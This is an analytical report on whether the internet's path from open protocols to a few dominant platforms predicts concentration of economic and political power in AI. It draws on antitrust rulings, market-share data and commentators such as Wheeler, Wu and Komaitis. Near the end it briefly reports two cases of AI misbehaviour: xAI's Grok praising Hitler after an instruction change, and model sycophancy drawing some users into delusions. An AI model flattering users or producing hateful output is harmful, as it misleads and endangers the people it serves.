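# What the internet's consolidation can and cannot tell us about AI and concentrated power

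## What the internet's consolidation was, and what people infer from it

The internet grew out of publicly funded research. When it reached the general public in the 1990s, many people expected it to spread power, because anyone could connect a machine, publish a page or start a service without permission from a broadcaster or telephone company. The internet's consolidation was the shift, over the following two decades, of a growing share of users, traffic and revenue to a few firms, chiefly Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. This report uses "the internet precedent" to mean this history, from open beginnings to a few dominant platforms, when people cite it as evidence about artificial intelligence (AI). They disagree about what it shows, partly because the consolidation was uneven.

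### What stayed open and what did not

The internet works in layers, each built on the one below. Near the bottom are TCP/IP, the protocols that split data into packets and carry them between machines. Above them is HTTP, which browsers use to request web pages. Nobody owns these protocols, and anyone may write software that follows them. According to Khoo (2026), in *The 6 Phases of the Death of the Open Internet*, Tim Berners-Lee, who created the World Wide Web, and CERN, the physics laboratory where he worked, released the technology royalty-free. In *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, a 2023 memo for engineers who write protocols, Nottingham credits the internet's early spread partly to the fact that nobody needs permission to connect to it or launch an application on it.

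That is still the case. Even the sale of site names is a competitive business: Geoff Huston (2026), in *Centrality in the DNS*, put the share of the largest seller, GoDaddy, at 10.9% and that of the five largest together at 19%. The machines that deliver the sites are in fewer hands. In a count from January 2026 in *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026), Cloudflare, a company that delivers and shields other people's websites, accounted for 40.0% of the web address records with an identifiable network owner, and Amazon for 16.9%. (The method gives extra weight to providers that assign several addresses to one site.)

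The services that people reach over the open protocols consolidated much further. In the late 1990s, AltaVista, HotBot and Lycos competed in web search. Google then arrived with a cleaner page and better results and pushed them into irrelevance, according to *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026). Its share of worldwide search traffic has stayed between roughly 89% and 93% since 2015 and was 90.01% in March 2026, according to StatCounter figures reported by Search Engine Journal. Among social networks, Facebook outgrew MySpace and Friendster. Its parent company, Meta (2026), reported that 3.60 billion people a day used its apps in June 2026, though this figure does not measure market share.

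The phone market consolidated around two firms, Apple and Google. Their platforms run between 90% and 100% of mobile devices in the UK, according to an estimate by the country's competition regulator, the CMA, reported by The Independent. In October 2025 the CMA gave both companies "strategic market status", a designation that covers the distribution of apps. Each is a gatekeeper, a firm that others must go through to reach users or to get an input they need. In advertising, WPP Media estimated in 2026 that the three largest sellers outside China (Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Amazon) control 57.6% of the market. No publisher remains among the world's ten largest sellers, according to Axios' *Ad market reaches its highest share of GDP* (2026). Cloud computing, the renting out of computing power, has three leaders, none close to a majority. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26%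 of the market, down three points in a year, while Microsoft had 19% and Google 16%, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026).

### Four forces

Most explanations of this history rely on some mixture of four forces.

Economies of scale exist where the cost per user falls as the number of users grows. Suppose a program costs $10 million to write and almost nothing to copy. It costs $10 per user with a million users and ten cents per user with a hundred million, so the larger firm can undercut the smaller one or give the product away. Delivery has economies of scale too. Nottingham points out that a content delivery network, which keeps copies of websites on machines near their readers, can serve a page for a fraction of what the site's owner would pay to do it alone. The extreme case is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could.

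A network effect makes a product more valuable to each user as others join. Huston illustrates this with the office fax machine of the 1980s in *An economic perspective on Internet centrality* (APNIC Blog, 2023). The first machine was nearly useless, and each new one gave the existing owners somebody else to write to. With *n* machines there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten machines allow 45 and a hundred allow 4,950. This is the reasoning behind Metcalfe's law, the rule of thumb that a network's value grows with the square of the number of users. People have argued about the exact rate for forty years, but hardly anyone disputes that the value rises as more users join.

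Switching costs are the money, time or data a user loses by changing supplier. Someone who moves from an iPhone to an Android phone may have to buy apps again and learn a new system. The Independent reports that UK users seldom make this move. High switching costs can let a firm keep customers who would not choose it if they were starting fresh.

Data feedback is a loop in which use produces data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more use. A search engine that records which results people click can rank the next person's results better. Peter Norvig of Google said in 2011, "We don't have better algorithms than anyone else. We just have more data" (quoted on the APNIC Blog). The loop resembles a network effect, except that the benefit depends on the company using the data. A fax owner benefits directly when other people own fax machines, while a person searching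 benefits from other people's searches only if the search company uses its records of them. A rival without those records gains nothing from the searches.

### Economics or protocols

Huston is chief scientist at APNIC, the organization that hands out internet addresses in Asia and the Pacific, and has made the fullest case that economics rather than protocol design drove the outcome. He argues in the APNIC Blog essay that the engineers who designed the protocols took care to give no single party control, with the root of the naming system as perhaps the one exception. The giants arose anyway, so he expects little from replacing the protocols, whether with blockchains or anything else.

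His own explanation starts with the need to assemble workers and capital, which used to limit a firm's size. A digital service can take on another customer at almost no cost, so that limit no longer applies, and patents, data and network effects then protect whoever is ahead. To the usual four causes, Huston adds venture investors' preference for funding companies that could become monopolies, since a monopoly pays better than one competitor among many. He ranks this preference, along with very large data sets, as the most critical factor.

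Email is good evidence that an open standard does not determine who runs the service. Its protocols let anyone run a mail server and exchange messages with all the others. But Nottingham explains that the fight against spam has made running a server laborious, and that a large provider can cripple a small one by deciding to distrust its mail, so people hand the job to big companies. Chat also has an open protocol, XMPP, which allows users of one service to write to users of another, but many of its largest operators declined to connect their services.

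The positive claim, that economic forces caused the consolidation, is harder to establish because law and corporate conduct were changing the same markets at the same time. Khoo denies that the outcome was inevitable and points to choices such as the US government's decision in 2007 to let Google buy DoubleClick, then the largest advertising technology company. According to Vaheesan, two US federal judges have since ruled that Google illegally maintained its monopolies in search and in advertising tools, though neither ordered a breakup. Both sides have appealed in the search case and asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. If the search ruling stands, scale and data feedback may explain how Google came to lead the market, but they do not fully explain how it kept a share near 90% for a decade.

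Huston's view has also changed. In 2023 he wrote that capital requirements had not been high enough to keep competitors out of the dominant firms' markets. APNIC Blog's *The inevitability of centrality* (2025) summarizes a talk in which he argued that networking had become practically free and that the real costs were land, electricity and cooling, which favor concentration. In 2026 he drew the parallel with AI himself, seeing "the same tussle" there, with the digital giants investing quickly to secure lasting dominance and shut out competitors.

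### Hovenkamp's objection

The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp thinks this picture is exaggerated. In October 2026 he responded to the European Commission in his newsletter, The Monopoly Problem, under the title *When Are Internet Platforms “Winner Take All”?*. In guidelines from the previous month, the Commission had described "winner-takes-all" markets as increasingly common and attributed them to scale economies, network effects and switching costs. Hovenkamp finds no support for the claim. More than 25 million e-commerce sites are active, he writes, and over a million new firms enter online commerce every year. Digital newspapers and magazines have strong network effects, yet hundreds or thousands of them compete.

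Hovenkamp finds few monopolies even among the largest technology companies, though he counts Google's positions in search and advertising tools as two. He insists that market share be measured by product, and a very large company may dominate the markets for few of its products. Amazon has about 40% of online retail but only 4% when offline shops are counted as competitors. Microsoft has 65% of desktop operating systems and 5% of search. A US court found that Facebook was not a monopolist, and that decision is now under appeal.

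His main explanation is product differentiation. If rival networks offer the same thing, customers drift to the biggest. Search engines all tried to do the same job, which favored the leader. *The Economist* and *The New York Times* offer different things, so many readers subscribe to both. Economists call using several suppliers at once multihoming, and it weakens any one supplier's hold on its customers.

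The market shares are stronger evidence than the count of sites. Twenty-five million shops may all depend on the same few companies for their visitors, and easy entry into retail is little evidence of easy entry into the search and advertising services that shops rely on. Hovenkamp also asks mostly about single dominant firms. Apple's 31% share of phones worldwide is not a monopoly, but an app developer who wants to reach nearly every phone in Britain still has to deal with both Apple and Google. The precedent is still limited, though, because the same forces were present across much of the internet and produced one winner in search, two in phones and thousands of sellers in publishing.

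### The inference to AI

Applying this history to AI requires a few more terms. An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training sets those numbers by running the program over large amounts of data. Its cost is mostly fixed, because the developer pays it whether ten people or a billion use the model. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task, and its cost grows with use. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. An open-weight model is one that other people can run themselves by downloading its trained parameters. AI also has layers, from chips and cloud computing up through models to applications such as chatbots.

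With those terms in place, the argument from the internet runs as follows.

1. The internet began open: anyone could connect to it, build on it and publish.
2. Economies of scale, network effects, switching costs and data feedback then moved much of its use to a few firms.
3. The same forces act on AI.
4. Therefore AI will consolidate too.

The first premise is true of the protocols and of the early web. It supports a forecast about AI's openness only if AI also began open, which some analysts deny. The second premise is a claim about causes. It is weaker to the extent that lax merger control or illegal conduct contributed to the consolidation, because the same forces might have a different result under stricter enforcement. Publishing also poses a difficulty for it, because network effects did not produce a dominant firm there.

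Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which requires the forces to be about as strong in AI as they were in search or social networking. A fax owner gains when a neighbor buys a fax machine, but whether one person's use of a chatbot makes it better for the next person is a factual question, and the answer may differ between firms. The cost structure differs too, since every answer from a model costs something to produce, while a copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing. And because the internet consolidated unevenly by layer, the conclusion in line 4 needs to specify a layer. For example, AI could end up with one dominant chip supplier and thousands of applications.

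### Three conclusions that get run together

People who accept the argument tend to draw three conclusions from it and treat them as one: AI markets will concentrate, the early openness of AI will not last, and a few people will gain power over the rest. The internet's history shows that some of these can happen without the others.

Market concentration means that a few firms hold most of a market. Search is about as concentrated as a market gets, but the web is still open, and anyone may publish a page or launch a rival search engine. Openness can also disappear without one firm dominating. When large chat services refused to connect with one another, each became a closed system, though users still had several to choose from.

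Power is concentrated when a few people can decide things for many others who have no practical way to refuse. Nottingham defines centralization similarly, as a state in which one entity or a small group can exclusively observe, control or extract rent from some function of the internet. He distinguishes this from market concentration, which he notes does not always indicate a competition problem. Three companies hold 61% of the cloud market, but a customer of one can move to another, which limits what each can demand.

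Power can also be more concentrated than the market is. Huston found that ten networks ran the name servers behind 67% of the queries in a one-day sample from May 2026, down from 76% in 2022. He judged that market only slightly centralized by the usual measures. But all ten operators are American, so one government has legal authority over them all.

Khoo treats the internet's market and political history as one story, in which a few companies closed the open internet and it came to support authoritarian power. Two of his own examples, the Arab Spring and Barack Obama's first presidential campaign, count against this, because both drew on networked communication while, by his account, the platforms were already consolidating. The four lines above are therefore not enough to support a forecast that AI will put a few people in control of the rest. Anyone making that forecast must also show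 that the people affected could not switch to another supplier, and that courts, governments and rivals would either fail to restrain the firms or side with them.

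## The case that AI is repeating the internet's path

People who expect AI to follow the internet's path often argue that similar forces act on both, and that the companies that consolidated the internet already own much of what an AI developer needs. They therefore expect AI to consolidate faster than the internet did, and around some of the same companies. Tom Wheeler made this case in a Brussels speech, *Tenth Anniversary of EU Open Internet Regulation* (2026). He chaired the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, when it adopted rules in 2015 that required broadband companies to carry all internet traffic on equal terms.

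### Wheeler's three bottlenecks

In Wheeler's account, when the platforms were small they needed the internet's open standards and broadband networks that would carry a startup's traffic as readily as anyone else's. They championed open networks because a telephone or cable company could otherwise have charged them for reaching its subscribers. Once they had grown, they built closed services on top of the open internet and used their control of data and distribution to hold off competitors. In Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), a longer version of the speech, Wheeler compares this to climbing a ladder and pulling it up.

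These companies now lead in AI, he continues, and they control three bottlenecks.

- **Data.** Developers need large and varied data to train a model. An owner that refuses to license its data, or keeps it in a format nobody else can use, can hold rivals back.
- **Computing power.** Wheeler puts three companies' share of the world's cloud capacity at about two-thirds, and all three are also competing in AI. He cites a McKinsey estimate that the world will spend $5.2 trillion on AI data centers by 2030, and asks whether the money is buying better AI or a permanent advantage over anyone who cannot spend as much.
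- **Models.** Most leading models are closed, and other companies' software reaches them through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program uses to call on another. The model's owner decides what the commands can do and when to withdraw them. When OpenAI changed the ones for its GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations. Wheeler thinks this sort of lock-in explains why closed models earn nearly all the revenue even though open ones are cheaper.

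The last step concerns applications. Wheeler expects most of AI's economic value to come from specialized uses in fields such as medicine, manufacturing and education, and a company that controls the bottlenecks could charge for access in all of them. It could also compete with its own customers. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a policy report from Vanderbilt University, points out that OpenAI sells its models to application developers while offering the public its own application, ChatGPT. The report recommends that model companies treat all developers who buy their models alike, a rule it adapts from the "net neutrality" that the law professor Tim Wu proposed for broadband in 2003.

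Wheeler's evidence is uneven. His cloud figure is roughly right, but three competing sellers are less of a bottleneck than one. He gives no example of a platform company refusing an AI rival data or computing power, though he says such favoritism is hard to observe. His one concrete case, the GPT-3.5 change, supports the idea that a model developer can become a gatekeeper. But OpenAI was not one of the companies that consolidated the internet, so the case provides little evidence about whether Google or Amazon will become one.

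### Wu on extraction

Wu's book *The Age of Extraction* is about what gatekeepers do once they are in place. By extraction he means taking money from the people who depend on a platform without giving them anything of value for it. He offered an example in Chicago Booth Review's *Are Big Tech's Regulators 'Cowards'?* (2025), a podcast interview. Amazon makes $57 billion a year by selling places at the top of its search results, which he says is more than double what all the world's newspapers make. Buyers get worse results and sellers pay to appear in them. ("Without value" is a little strong, since a new seller may find customers this way, but established sellers have to pay as well just to stay visible.)

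A network effect drives this consolidation. Wu illustrates it with the Tokyo fish market, where buyers and sellers attract each other. He says these forces push toward a limited number of platforms, but he doesn't think they always end in a monopoly. Etsy, for example, survives beside Amazon by specializing.

Wu is more guarded about AI than Wheeler, because he sees it as the technology most likely to replace Google search. He says Google recognized this danger at least ten years ago and began acquiring potential challengers, including the London laboratory DeepMind. He also says that Microsoft came close to acquiring OpenAI or otherwise neutralizing it, and that without antitrust scrutiny somebody would try to buy it. In this account, an incumbent can control the next technology only by buying or blocking whoever is developing it, and governments can prevent that. Wu's main precedent is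 AT&T, the old US telephone monopoly, which expanded into broadcasting, film, computing and semiconductors before US authorities pushed it out of each.

A different legal structure may not be enough to keep AI companies from following the same path. Wu argues that Google's founders meant well but put their intentions in a letter to investors instead of in the company's legal structure, and that shareholder pressure wore them down. His host, the economist Luigi Zingales, replied that OpenAI had the right structure, as a nonprofit, but had just received permission to become a for-profit corporation. Wu conceded the point and said that a company may need both good intentions and the right structure.

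### Why copying may not dislodge the leaders

A company can also stay ahead when everyone knows how its product works. *Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2024) applies to AI a theory that the economist David Teece proposed in 1986 to explain why inventors so often lose the profits from their inventions to others. In Teece's theory, who profits depends on two conditions. One is appropriability, meaning how well the inventor can keep others from copying. The other is control of complementary assets, which are the other things a company needs to sell the invention, such as factories, distribution or a trusted brand. If copying is easy and the complementary assets are scarce, the profits go to whoever owns the assets.

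Azoulay and colleagues think copying in AI will be hard to prevent for long. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and patents offer little protection. Secrecy works better for now, because training a model takes practical knowledge that isn't in textbooks. But engineers change jobs, and files leak. In March 2023, a week after Meta began taking requests for access to its Llama model, someone posted the model's parameters on the message board 4chan. By the end of that year, 30% of the language models introduced by startups and academic groups were derived from Llama. Customers still kept adopting the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which suggests that competitors needed more than access to a good model.

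The paper lists six complementary assets that they may have lacked:

1. **A computing environment for training**, meaning chips, networks and the software to run them. Meta's plan to install 350,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2024 came to about $10 billion at retail prices.
2. **The capacity to serve a model**, which includes running it for millions of people and building it into browsers and messaging apps.
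3. **Safety and governance procedures.** Strict safety rules would favor companies that already have these, much as concentration among web service providers rose after Europe's privacy law, the GDPR.
4. **Benchmarks and metrics**, the tests that people use to compare models. Leading companies help to pay for and design them.
5. **Training data that is not public.** If courts require licenses for copyrighted work, only well-funded companies may be able to buy enough of it.
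6. **Data network effects**, the feedback loop familiar from search, fed here by users' corrections. The authors thought it too early to say whether these would favor large companies.

From this they predict a few dominant model companies, with newcomers confined to applications. They compare this to smartphones, where anyone can write an app, and many people do, but Apple and Google own the operating systems and set the terms. They also allow for one "rogue" giant that gives its models away for its own reasons, as Google did with its Android phone software and as Meta was doing in 2024. That would lower costs for application developers, but it would not necessarily bring in new model companies. Android's open license didn't produce many new phone operating systems, and Google later tightened its control over parts of Android.

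Some of the facts in Azoulay and colleagues' account are out of date. They credited Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, with helping startups and universities build on open models. Nvidia has since bought Hugging Face, according to *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026). That is what we would expect if large companies gather up complementary assets. But two young companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have also overtaken Google in building models, and neither stayed confined to applications. Azoulay and colleagues thought the leaders would probably come from the existing giants, but they allowed that the important assets might be ones nobody had yet identified, in which case newcomers could lead an equally concentrated industry. So their theory is more useful for predicting how many companies will lead than which ones.

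### Personal agents as the next gateway

The largest companies are now targeting applications too, where the theory left room for newcomers. Since the middle of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released AI agents for the general public. The agents carry out tasks for their users, such as ordering groceries or booking a doctor's appointment. In November, the Open Markets Institute, an antitrust advocacy group, responded with *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a report on who will control these agents.

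In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, George Colville (2026) writes that each company wants its agent to replace dozens of apps and websites as the one interface through which people shop, read the news and deal with the government. That would put the company in a stronger position than a search engine, because someone searching for a hotel sees a list to choose from, while someone using an agent may see only the booking. The company could charge merchants high commissions, favor advertisers, or use what it knows about a customer to work out the highest price that person would pay. It could also influence which political news people see. Colville's most serious worry is that the company could coerce people by threatening to withhold the access to essential services that its agent provides.

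He grants that competition would reduce these dangers, because people would leave an agent that treated them badly if they could easily switch. His case therefore depends on the claim that today's platforms start too far ahead. To support this claim, the institute counted the products each company can connect to its assistant. Google has 29, including Gmail, Maps, Chrome and Android, and Microsoft has 18. An agent that can already read someone's email and calendar needs less setup, and the owner of a phone's operating system can put its own agent on the home screen.

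The count measures opportunity, though, and a company can fail to use it. Apple controls one of the two main phone platforms, yet Colville himself describes its struggle to make its assistant, Siri, workable. ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, sees an advantage for newcomers, because a newcomer can embed its assistant in many companies' platforms at once, while an established company must either build its own or rely on a potential rival. If agents do become gatekeepers, they could also displace the existing gatekeepers. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Agentic Information Future* project considers it possible that agents will replace search and social media as the main way people find information. Consumer agents have been on general sale for only a few months, so it is too early to tell whether Gmail's users will prefer Google's agent.

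### What the Google remedies did about AI

Two US courts have had to decide how far Google's power in older markets might extend into AI. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly by paying phone makers and carriers to install its search engine exclusively. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022, according to Vaheesan. The Justice Department then asked for remedies that would also cover generative AI. Suarez and Berger report in *Agentic AI Future* that the department cited internal documents about making Google's AI model, Gemini, the "primary agent" in the Chrome browser. Mehta seemed doubtful that the remedies in a search case could cover generative AI.

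His September 2025 ruling forbids exclusive contracts for distributing the Gemini app, along with Search, Chrome and Google Assistant, and orders Google to share some of its search index and user data with rivals, according to the Department of Justice. But Google kept Chrome and may still pay for non-exclusive placement. The ban also does not stop Google from building Gemini into its own browser and phones.

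AI was also a reason for restraint. Mehta wrote that no rival had taken market share from Google, but that generative AI products "may yet prove to be game changers," as quoted in MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies*. Judge Leonie Brinkema, who heard the advertising case, reasoned similarly in September 2026 when she declined to make Google sell its advertising exchange or the tool that publishers use to sell space. She instead ordered Google to make them work with competitors' products for six years. Karina Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, reports that Brinkema considered AI a possible threat to the market for display advertising on the open web, and that this weighed against a breakup. Her order does not cover Google's AI products.

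Both judges held back partly because AI might weaken Google without their intervention. Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* defends that judgment, arguing that generative AI disrupted Google's business before any remedy could. Montoya thinks events since 2025 have shown the opposite. Google's share of search traffic has barely moved, which favors her view, but that share excludes questions people now ask chatbots instead. Alphabet's stock rose 45% between the search ruling and September 2026, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026), which suggests investors expected neither AI nor the courts to harm the company much.

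The dispute continues in the appeals court, where state enforcers have asked for a ban on the default payments. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes their argument that Google otherwise stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct." The lawsuits may have mattered more than the remedies. Barry Lynn, who directs the Open Markets Institute, says in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* (Hendrix, 2026) that years in court kept Google from a series of disruptive takeovers. If he's right, the cases did some of what Wu wanted even though neither ended in a breakup.

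### Do incumbents carry their power over?

The internet's history fits this claim poorly. Most of its winners were newcomers, such as Google and Facebook, and Microsoft's dominance of personal computers did not win it the search market. If AI repeated that pattern, today's platforms would lose to younger companies.

The later history fits the claim better. Google entered online video by buying YouTube and phones by buying Android, two of the more than 260 acquisitions that Vaheesan says it made between 2001 and 2020. Wu's account fits both periods because the outcome depends on whether governments stop the incumbent from buying or excluding its successors. In his account, though, power carries over only if governments don't intervene, so a forecast about AI has to include a forecast about enforcement.

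OpenAI and Anthropic are the hardest cases for Wheeler's argument. Google had invented the transformer, owned DeepMind, and had more data, computing power and users than either company, yet both overtook it. But they had help from incumbents. Microsoft financed OpenAI and supplied its computing power, and Amazon and Google did the same for Anthropic. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the industry, saw such partnerships as a way for dominant companies to neutralize challengers. Kaltheuner and Saari describe a similar dependence in Europe, where much of the value that even successful AI companies create goes to American AI developers, and ultimately to the cloud companies that supply and compete with those developers.

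This is good evidence that the older companies will make money from AI, but it is less clear whether they will control it. A cloud company that supplies a developer's chips and owns some of its shares has influence over that developer, but a developer with several suppliers can play them off against one another. Google's investment in Anthropic did not stop Anthropic from overtaking Google.

The supply of data offers firmer evidence that power carries over to AI. According to Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market*, publishers reportedly cannot keep Google's AI from using their pages without also hurting their visibility in Google search. Publishers can more easily refuse a company without a dominant search engine, or ask it to pay, because it can't threaten their visibility in the same way. Google's position in search therefore lets it get material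 for AI on terms that OpenAI and Anthropic can't demand, regardless of which company has the best model.

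## The case that AI started out centralized

Wheeler fears that AI will close up as the internet did. Konstantinos Komaitis, a former senior director at the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, thinks that comparison is too favorable to AI. In *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet* (2026), he argues that AI, unlike the internet, did not begin open. If he's right, AI doesn't meet the first premise of the argument from the internet, and the outlook is worse than the precedent suggests.

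### The escape hatch

Komaitis starts from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative liberty (freedom from interference) and positive liberty (the ability to direct one's own life). He thinks the early internet served both, because people could publish freely and leave a service they disliked or build another. Platforms later weakened both, but TCP/IP and HTTP are still open, and he calls them a "structural escape hatch." For example, a newspaper that Facebook buries in its feed can still run a website.

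He sees no such way out with AI. Like Wheeler, he points to the data and computing power that a few companies control. Most people can use the most capable systems only on their owners' terms. Companies are also building AI into services that people already rely on, which makes it harder to opt out. And an assistant that suggests our words and filters our options takes over some of the judgment that democracy requires of citizens.

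His argument runs as follows.

1. The internet's design dispersed power and let people leave.
2. Companies and political actors captured much of it anyway.
3. AI's design concentrates power and makes leaving difficult.
4. Therefore AI will fare worse. Komaitis puts the probability that it will, on balance, enable democracy at "effectively zero."

### From the stronger case to the weaker

Philosophers call this an argument *a fortiori*. If a thick rope snapped under a load, a thinner rope of the same material would snap too. The material must be the same because the inference holds only if the two cases don't differ in some other way that affects the result.

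Komaitis counts the internet's openness as a protection, but it also helped the platforms, which by Wheeler's account relied on it while they were small. If openness helped them capture the internet, a system without it is not necessarily worse off. A legislature may also find it easier to regulate a handful of AI companies than millions of websites, though an authoritarian government may find those few companies easier to commandeer.

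Even if we set those differences aside, the argument only sets an upper limit on AI's chances. Suppose an open network had a one-in-three chance of supporting democracy on balance, and happened not to do so. A system with weaker protections would then have a chance below one in three, which could mean 30% or 1%. To get to "effectively zero" this way, Komaitis would have to show that the internet's own chances were close to zero, and he can't show that from a single history. He also says the capture was incomplete, because whistleblowers could still publish and civil society could still organize.

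His proposals are also hard to reconcile with his forecast. He asks for rules that would let users move between AI systems, public money for nonprofit AI research, and enforceable access to data. These measures would have little point if the outcome were settled. Perhaps he means that the chance is near zero if AI stays on its present course. That claim is easier to defend, but it makes the forecast depend on whether governments will act, and we can learn little about that from the internet's design.

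### Cheap publishing, expensive models

Jerusalem Demsas describes AI's structure in much the same way but is less gloomy about its effects. In The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* (2026), she writes that the internet, smartphones and social media made information cheap to produce, so many more people produced it. She argues that AI is making production extremely expensive and leaving it to a few.

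Demsas treats the model as the producer, and only the largest companies and states can afford the computing power to run a frontier model. If the producer is instead the person who asks ChatGPT for a pamphlet, pamphlets have never been cheaper to produce, since a chatbot can write a page for a fraction of a cent. Demsas adds that the leading developers use overlapping training data and hire from the same few thousand researchers, so their models may differ less than one would expect from the number of companies.

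In a footnote, she considers the obvious objection that billions of people can use the same few models for different ends, and that a model can be used to argue for or against almost any position. She answers that varied output does not mean production is dispersed. She notes that printing presses turned out books that contradicted each other while gatekeeping institutions still oversaw what got printed.

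The strength of this answer depends on what people ask for. Someone who asks whether tariffs raise prices gets the conclusion from the model, while someone who requests the best case for tariffs has already chosen the conclusion and gets only the prose. Dylan Matthews writes in *Pro-social media* that an internal OpenAI study found that about half of ChatGPT use is asking something rather than producing a text or completing a task. Demsas's point is strongest for that half, but the other half may be less varied than it looks. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) reviews research on writing, idea generation and visual art, and reports that language models make individuals more productive while narrowing the range of ideas.

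Her evidence that AI answers are replacing a wider set of sources comes from studies of Google searches. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center found that people were half as likely to click on a link when an AI summary appeared above the search results. They ended their browsing session after 26% of these searches, compared with 16% of those without a summary. Some of the gap may exist because Google shows summaries for simpler questions. A later study, from January and February 2026, found that the summaries cut clicks to other sites by 38%.

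Even if production is this concentrated, Demsas's own example suggests that the owners will find it hard to control their models' answers. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI instructed its chatbot, Grok, not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI had to reverse many of the changes. *The New York Times* later found that Grok had moved right on government and the economy but still leaned left on social questions. Demsas attributes this to the training text, which is largely English and liberal, and thinks a sustained effort costing a few hundred million dollars might overcome it. For now, an AI company seems to have less control over the slant of its model's answers than a newspaper owner has over an editorial page.

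### Influence moves back toward experts

The philosopher Dan Williams had made a related claim two months earlier, in an essay that Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) identifies as "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion." Social media, he argues, shifted influence from experts to the public, while language models are "a technocratising force" that shifts it back, in words quoted by Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*

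His explanation is mostly commercial. Social media companies profit from attention, which sensational posts attract. AI companies compete to sell expert-level answers, and dangerous or plainly false answers expose them to lawsuits and bad publicity. Williams also thinks models can convey expert opinion better than experts do. According to a summary by Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, he points out that a model will answer any number of follow-up questions without talking down to people.

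Demsas and Williams both see some good in this, though neither is sure of it. Demsas thinks a handful of AI models may be restoring a shared view of reality that social media had broken up, but warns that a shared view needn't be a true one. Williams hopes the models will weaken conspiracy theories and quack science. According to Hvylya, he calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mainly on his own use of the models. He grants that experts are often biased or wrong, and he expects an effect only "at the margin." He thinks bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would probably do more to reduce right-wing populism than any change in media.

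Matthews, whose argument Williams builds on, compares language models to American network television. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinnertime were tuned to one of three newscasts, which gave Americans a largely shared picture of events but also shared blind spots. In 1961, for example, the head of CBS fired a journalist for "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the South. Matthews's main doubt about his theory concerns sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. In long conversations, this has led some people into delusions, which are the opposite of a shared reality.

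Demsas and Williams therefore accept much of what Komaitis says about centralization without drawing his conclusion about democracy. But they focus mainly on what people will come to believe, while he also asks whether people can refuse. Roper raises that second concern against Williams, writing that people without open models have to get their answers, however accurate, from gatekeepers with no interest in speaking truth to power. A company could provide good answers for years and then change its policy, and its users would need an alternative.

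### Was AI ever open, and is there a way out?

The contrast between an open internet and a closed AI depends partly on the dates chosen. Komaitis in effect compares the internet after it opened to the public with AI after it became expensive. Until the early 1990s, the networks that became the internet mainly served universities, laboratories and companies doing government-funded research. Outsiders could read the technical specifications long before they could get a connection. AI had a similar period, when Google's researchers published the transformer and anyone could read how it worked.

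He still has a point about what came next. Once the internet opened, a household needed only a computer, a modem and a subscription to get online, whereas someone who reads the transformer paper today still needs the chips and the data to train a model.

Open-weight models spare their users much of that expense because someone else has already paid for the training. Komaitis acknowledges them but calls them exceptions. Demsas notes that older models now run on a single workstation, while training one is "a different question." But once people have copies of an open-weight model, the developer can't take them back, and Komaitis values that same property in the internet's protocols.

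In one respect, open-weight models are a better way out than the internet offered. People who leave Facebook for a personal website lose their audience, because their friends are still on Facebook. Switching from ChatGPT to a downloaded model has no such effect, and users give up mostly quality and convenience. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones.

### What an open protocol for AI would have to do

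In *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), Vinton Cerf and Mallik Tatipamula listed the reasons the internet's protocols succeeded. Cerf helped design TCP/IP and now works at Google, and Tatipamula is at Ericsson. The protocols were simple, and stable interfaces between the layers let people improve one without rebuilding the rest. The network only delivered packets, leaving the machines at its edges to process them. No company or government owned the result. They wrote that AI lacked anything like the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that develops internet standards.

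To give users a way out of centralized AI, a standard would have to be free for anyone to use and make suppliers interchangeable, and no supplier could have the power to rewrite it in its own favor. HTTP makes web hosts interchangeable, since a site can move to another host without its readers noticing. Alex Komoroske, a former Google product director, also wants users to be able to take what an assistant has learned about them to another company. In Techdirt's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future* (2025), he accepts that a few companies may have to run the models, but warns that letting them store this context too ties each user to one company.

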